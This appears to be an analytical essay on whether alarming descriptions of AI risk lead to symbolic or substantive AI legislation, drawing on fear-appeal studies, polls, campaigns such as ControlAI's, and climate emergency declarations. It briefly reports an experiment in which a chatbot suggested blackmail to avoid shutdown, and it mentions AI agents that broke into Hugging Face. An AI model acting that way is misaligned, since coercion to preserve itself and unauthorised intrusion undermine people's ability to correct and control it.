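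Timing may matter as much as content. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. Moses points out that legislators can make a law take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote. The leading developers released several new models in the autumn of 2026 alone, and the law will have to apply to whatever they have built by the time it takes effect.

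## Whether the way advocates describe AI risk makes symbolic responses more likely

California's December bills include a temporary ban on self-improving AI, the sort of law that many campaigners hope public alarm will produce. Others who share their worries expect alarm to produce more statements like the Paris Call. The two groups disagree about how advocates should describe AI risk, especially about whether to tell people that AI could kill everyone.

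Some think that alarm leads to symbolic responses when advocates don't ask for anything specific. A minister who hears that AI may end humanity, but not which rule would help, can respond by holding a summit. Others reply that only alarm creates the will for strong measures, because no government will take on one of its richest industries over a modest problem. Some campaigners would rather talk about jobs, children and the accountability of companies. This probably wins more allies, but a coalition that agrees on little may settle for a weak law. These views could all be partly true, since alarm might create political will that advocates then waste by making a vague request.

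### When fear leads to action

Most research on frightening messages comes from health campaigns. The psychologist Kim Witte proposed the best-known theory in 1992. In her theory, a smoker who reads about lung cancer first judges how bad the disease is and how likely he is to get it. If the danger seems minor, he ignores the message. If it seems serious, he considers whether quitting would protect him and whether he could quit. If he thinks both are true, he tries to control the danger. If not, he controls his fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warnings are exaggerated.

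In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in total, from studies of fear appeals, which are messages meant to persuade people by frightening them. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the message would respond more strongly than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations when the message also told people they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't.

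So fear worked about twice as well alongside a remedy, but it still worked a little without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which it backfired, which counts against Witte's prediction of avoidance. An earlier review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues fits her theory better, though it included only six experiments. Each varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective remedy.

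These studies measured individual behaviour, such as getting vaccinated, not legislation. A smoker can quit without anyone else's agreement, whereas a voter who fears AI can only ask other people to act. Health research also has no close equivalent of a symbolic law.

Witte's theory suggests how alarm could lead to a symbolic response. A legislator who is frightened of AI but knows of no law that would help is like a smoker who thinks he can't quit. Voting for a declaration might relieve the fear without reducing the danger. Nobody seems to have tested this on legislators. Sunstein's probability neglect, by contrast, would lead frightened people to demand action whether or not they knew of a remedy.

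An experiment on climate messages measured both an easy response and one that took more effort. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported testing 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 percentage points. Participants could also do a tedious number-spotting task that paid for planting trees. None of the interventions made them do more of it, and several made them do less. If politicians respond the same way, alarm will lead to many speeches but few difficult votes. But participants may have given up on the task because they were bored, and a legislator's vote depends on many things besides effort.

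### What AI messages change

Warnings about extinction change what people think of AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about existential risks, others read about AI's benefits or about immediate harms such as bias, and a control group read nothing. The items on existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

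Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether stories about AI causing extinction distract people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence that they do. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was close to statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

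This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence against Emily Bender's complaint that talk of extinction uses up policymakers' time, because legislators can hold only a limited number of hearings, while a survey respondent can worry about two things at once. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition and to rate AI policies, but their article reports only perceptions of risk and benefit.

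The content of a message may matter more than its wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 718 Americans read neutral articles about AI. Half the articles used human terms, such as saying that models "think", and half described the same systems as mechanisms. The wording had little or no effect on people's views about losing control of AI, the replacement of workers or safety testing. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their perceptions of AI changed substantially. However, the warnings differed from the neutral articles in both tone and substance, so the experiment can't show which caused the change.

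Frames other than extinction can also increase support for regulating AI. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI and the environment increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

None of this research shows which rules people would accept. One of the opening questions in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another survey experiment, is how far people agree that "AI requires regulation". Someone who wants warning labels on chatbots and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could both strongly agree. A frame could therefore raise average agreement a great deal and still leave legislators free to require only warning labels.

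### Which message makes people act

Campaigners care more about who will sign, write or march than about opinions. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take steps such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

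Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three ideas from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They concede that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. Their survey method also only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so the theme that came last could still have increased the number of people willing to write to Congress.

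In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, reported similar results from a trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The index sets the top theme at 100, so these scores don't mean that extinction moved a seventh as many people as environmental harms did. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

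Two studies therefore suggest that warning about extinction is a poor way to mobilise the general public. But campaigns don't always need the general public. A message that has little effect on most people may strongly move a few, and a few committed people can visit many politicians. The British public may also need little persuading about regulation. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, describes the public as overwhelmingly in favour of more active regulation.

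Campaigns about everyday harms may also produce the symbolic responses that critics of alarm want to avoid. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophes, but they warn that such campaigns could get no further than age limits for chatbots or "symbolic bans". An age limit might protect children well and still do nothing about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. It would then be a substantive measure against one danger that also relieved tension among people worried about AI in general.

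Alarming content gets more attention on social media. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, 2026) that one of his videos had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. People who choose how to describe AI risk based on views will drift towards frightening descriptions, whatever the effect on laws.

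### Whether concern has collapsed

Some advocates of milder messages think talk of extinction has already backfired. They say the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings became more common.

There are good reasons to doubt this figure. The survey usually credited with it covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. The press release that announced the survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), lists seven key findings, and none is a fall of this kind. The fieldwork took place in June 2025, so the survey can supply only one of the two data points needed for a two-year trend. The other must come from a different survey, which may have used different wording or covered different countries. Four months after the press release, Trippenbach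 and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. Two of them work at Seismic, and one of the surveys they cite for that figure is Seismic's own.

The wording of a question can easily produce a gap as large as the one between 67% and 36%. According to Our World in Data, a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. TechSpot (2026) reports that a few months earlier, the Pew Research Center asked about AI in daily life and found that 52% were more concerned than excited. GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey of 15 countries that asked people to rank their worries for the next five years. The lowest figure comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a survey that asked people to name three possible causes of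 human extinction without suggesting any.

| What people were asked in 2026 | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | United States | 73% |
| Are you more concerned than excited about AI in daily life? | United States | 52% |
| Which issues are your top concerns for the next five years? | 15 countries | Just over a third chose AI |
| Which three events could cause human extinction? | United States | 34% named AI |

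Someone who thinks AI might be deadly but ranks inflation and war higher could count as worried in the first row but not in the third. Anyone who compared a "how concerned are you" question from one year with a ranking question from another could therefore find a steep drop in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

Polls that repeat the same question mostly show concern rising. The share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025, then to 34% in 2026. Each survey sampled only 300 people from a paid online panel, and the last increase of ten points has a margin of error of about seven. Pew's figure of 52% was up from 37% in 2021. In March the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier.

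Campaigners shouldn't take credit for the rise in concern, just as their critics shouldn't have blamed them for the supposed fall. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a September when people were angry about data centres and reading horror stories about rogue AI, while insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity this decade. Any of these could have changed the polls. If extinction messages raised concern by five points while growing familiarity with chatbots lowered it by 15, concern would fall by ten points even though the messages worked. To measure the messages' effect, a campaign would have to run them in randomly chosen places, then survey people both there and elsewhere.

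### What ControlAI's campaign obtained

ControlAI, a British non-profit, has tested alarming messages about AI most thoroughly. It warns openly about extinction and pays popular creators to do the same. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

Its staff also met politicians one at a time. By December 2025, more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties had publicly backed its statement, which cites the risk of extinction and calls for binding government regulation of the most powerful AI systems. This was impressive for a very small team, and it counts against the idea that politicians will avoid anyone who mentions extinction.

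The proposed rules have not become law. Labour promised them in its June 2024 manifesto, before the campaign began, and the King's Speech repeated the promise in weaker terms that July. By the summer of 2026 the bill had stalled. A hundred supporters would make up only about 15% of the House of Commons even if all of them were MPs, and some sit in the Lords. Signing also carried little risk for them, because they were asking ministers to keep a promise.

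So far, an alarming message has produced a show of concern but no law, though it's hard to say that the alarm was the reason. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration, and a gentler campaign would have met the same obstacle. A Canadian version of the campaign led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, but also not to a law.

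Britain did legislate on a more everyday harm. After people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women, the government moved to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Advocates of milder framing would predict this, but the harm had already happened, its victims could describe it, and ministers only had to extend an existing act. Those advantages come from the type of danger, so campaigners can't gain them by describing extinction risk differently.

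A fairer test would be whether the politicians who signed went on to table more amendments on frontier AI than similar colleagues who had never met ControlAI. If they did, the campaign probably had some effect. Politicians who agree to a meeting may already be interested, so ideally the team would choose at random whom to approach first.

### Climate emergencies

The campaign that persuaded governments to declare a climate emergency is the closest parallel to a campaign about extinction. Darebin, a council in Melbourne, made the first declaration in December 2016. More than 2,000 governments have followed, including about three-quarters of local authorities in Britain.

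Some climate emergency declarations were plainly symbolic. Canada's House of Commons passed one on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline.

Other cases are harder to judge. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, and eight weeks later the country adopted a legally binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. It is unclear how much the declaration contributed, because ministers had already asked their climate advisers about such a target in October 2018, and the advisers published their recommendation the day after the declaration. Protests by Extinction Rebellion that April may have made both the declaration and the target easier to pass.

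North Somerset Council, near Bristol, declared a climate emergency in February 2019 and a year later refused to let Bristol Airport expand. The refusal was costly, and councillors justified it partly on climate grounds, although residents had also complained about traffic and noise. National planning inspectors overturned it in 2022. The declaration may have changed how the council behaved, but the council did not have the final say over the expansion.

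Researchers have mostly studied the text of climate emergency declarations and the plans that followed. Candice Howarth, Matthew Lane and Sam Fankhauser examined British declarations in 2021 and described a gap between rhetoric and action. In 2023 the campaign group Climate Emergency UK scored every British council's climate action, and the average was about a third of the available marks. Councils might have scored even lower without declarations, so the low scores don't show that declarations were useless.

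There is little good evidence on whether declaring a climate emergency changed British councils' budgets or emissions, partly because it would be hard to get. So many councils declared that few are left for comparison, and those few probably cared less about the climate to begin with. The government's climate advisers estimate that a council directly controls only 2–5% of the emissions in its area. Even if a council eliminated all of those, the drop would be hard to see beside the effect of the national switch from coal to wind. Spending would be a better test. Because councils declared in different years, researchers could compare each council's climate spending before and after its declaration with that of councils that had not yet declared.

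The declarations suggest that emergency language spreads easily among bodies that give up little by using it. They don't show that the language weakened later policies, which critics of alarm need to establish.

### When emergencies license too much

Scholars of international relations have a different worry about alarm, that it can help leaders justify measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy or rule by decree. In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process "securitisation". A leader says that something faces a threat to its existence, and can justify such measures once an audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real.

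Warnings about a serious threat can lead to a response that is forceful rather than symbolic but still misdirected. In 2002 and 2003 the American government argued that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were a grave danger, Congress authorised war, and the invading forces found no such weapons.

Describing AI as a threat to national survival could lead governments to race to build it, which safety campaigners would hate. People who believe a technology will decide their country's fate may want their country to get it first. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. The export controls on Anthropic's models were closer to what some campaigners want, but fear of extinction doesn't seem to have been the main reason for them.

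Buzan and colleagues noticed that environmentalists often speak of threats to survival but seldom get exceptional measures. Climate emergency declarations fit that pattern. Perhaps the outcome depends on what powers officials already have. A town council gains few new powers by declaring an emergency, so the declaration is likely to be symbolic, but a president can use export controls to coerce a company within days. If this is right, campaigners who take an alarming message to the executive branch should worry more about overreaction than symbolic gestures.

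Alarm also gives opponents something to attack. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". One attack is poor evidence about the effect of a message that millions of people have heard. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money flowing to both camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it. If that continues, a law that needs votes from both parties will become harder to pass.

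### Tone and demand

How frightening a campaign's message is doesn't determine how precise its demand is, though people arguing about framing usually mix up the two. Five well-known campaigns varied in both respects.

| Campaign | Tone | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's open letter, March 2023 | Alarming | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading developer announced a pause |
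| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | Very alarming | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Summits and voluntary promises |
| ControlAI's British statement, 2025 | Very alarming | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | Over a hundred signatures, but no law by mid-2026 |
| Expert report for California, 2025 | Measured | Disclosure, incident reports and outside assessment | SB 53, without compulsory audits |
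| Joint declaration of AI priorities, 2026 | Measured | Principles such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" | Endorsements from left and right |

The May 2023 statement is the best example for people who think that raising alarm without requesting a specific policy encourages symbolic responses. Hundreds of experts warned of extinction in a single sentence that didn't ask for any particular law, and governments responded by holding meetings. The 2026 declaration suggests that calm messages have the same problem. Its supporters included Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, trade unions and a conservative think tank, but a company could agree to its demand to keep humans in charge without changing anything it does.

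ControlAI's demand is more precise, because anyone can check whether Parliament has passed binding rules. But it doesn't specify what the rules should require, so an act that only obliged developers to register their names would technically satisfy it.

The open letter shows that a precise demand isn't enough. Everyone could see that developers had ignored it, but this didn't make them stop. The letter mostly addressed companies that expected to fall behind if they paused alone, and it called for governments to step in only if the companies refused.

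The expert report for California is the only row that ends in a law, SB 53, and that law is weak. Both SB 53 and the stronger SB 1047 refer to catastrophic harm, and the demands changed more between the two bills than the tone did. Industry lobbying explains much of the difference, so SB 53 is only limited evidence that mild framing wins allies but loses substance. The five campaigns were hand-picked and had different audiences and budgets, so they can illustrate the distinction between tone and demand but can't measure the effect of either.

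No published study appears to link the way campaigners framed AI risk to what the resulting laws required. The experiments measure opinions and willingness to act, the polls measure worry, and the histories of campaigns lack a comparison group. This evidence therefore can't show whether talk of extinction causes symbolic laws or prevents them.

A campaign could test whether its wording affects how legislators respond by randomly assigning their offices to receive an alarming or calm letter, with or without a precise demand. Researchers would record which offices replied, sponsored a bill or offered an amendment. People who hadn't seen the letters would then judge whether each bill or amendment bound anyone and whether an outsider could check compliance. Trials with real campaigns are feasible. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes one in which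 researchers and Extinction Rebellion compared urgent and polite wording in advertisements that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users. American states also introduce hundreds of AI bills a year, enough for researchers to compare what sponsors said about each bill with what it would have required.

For now, campaigners have more reason to be precise than to change their tone. Research on fear suggests that a frightening message has about twice the effect when it includes a remedy. A precise demand also makes it obvious when officials have responded only symbolically, just as the Seoul deadline made it obvious which companies hadn't published a safety framework. But a campaign can make a precise demand for the wrong thing. A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have ended that September, long before developers had built the agents that broke into Hugging Face.
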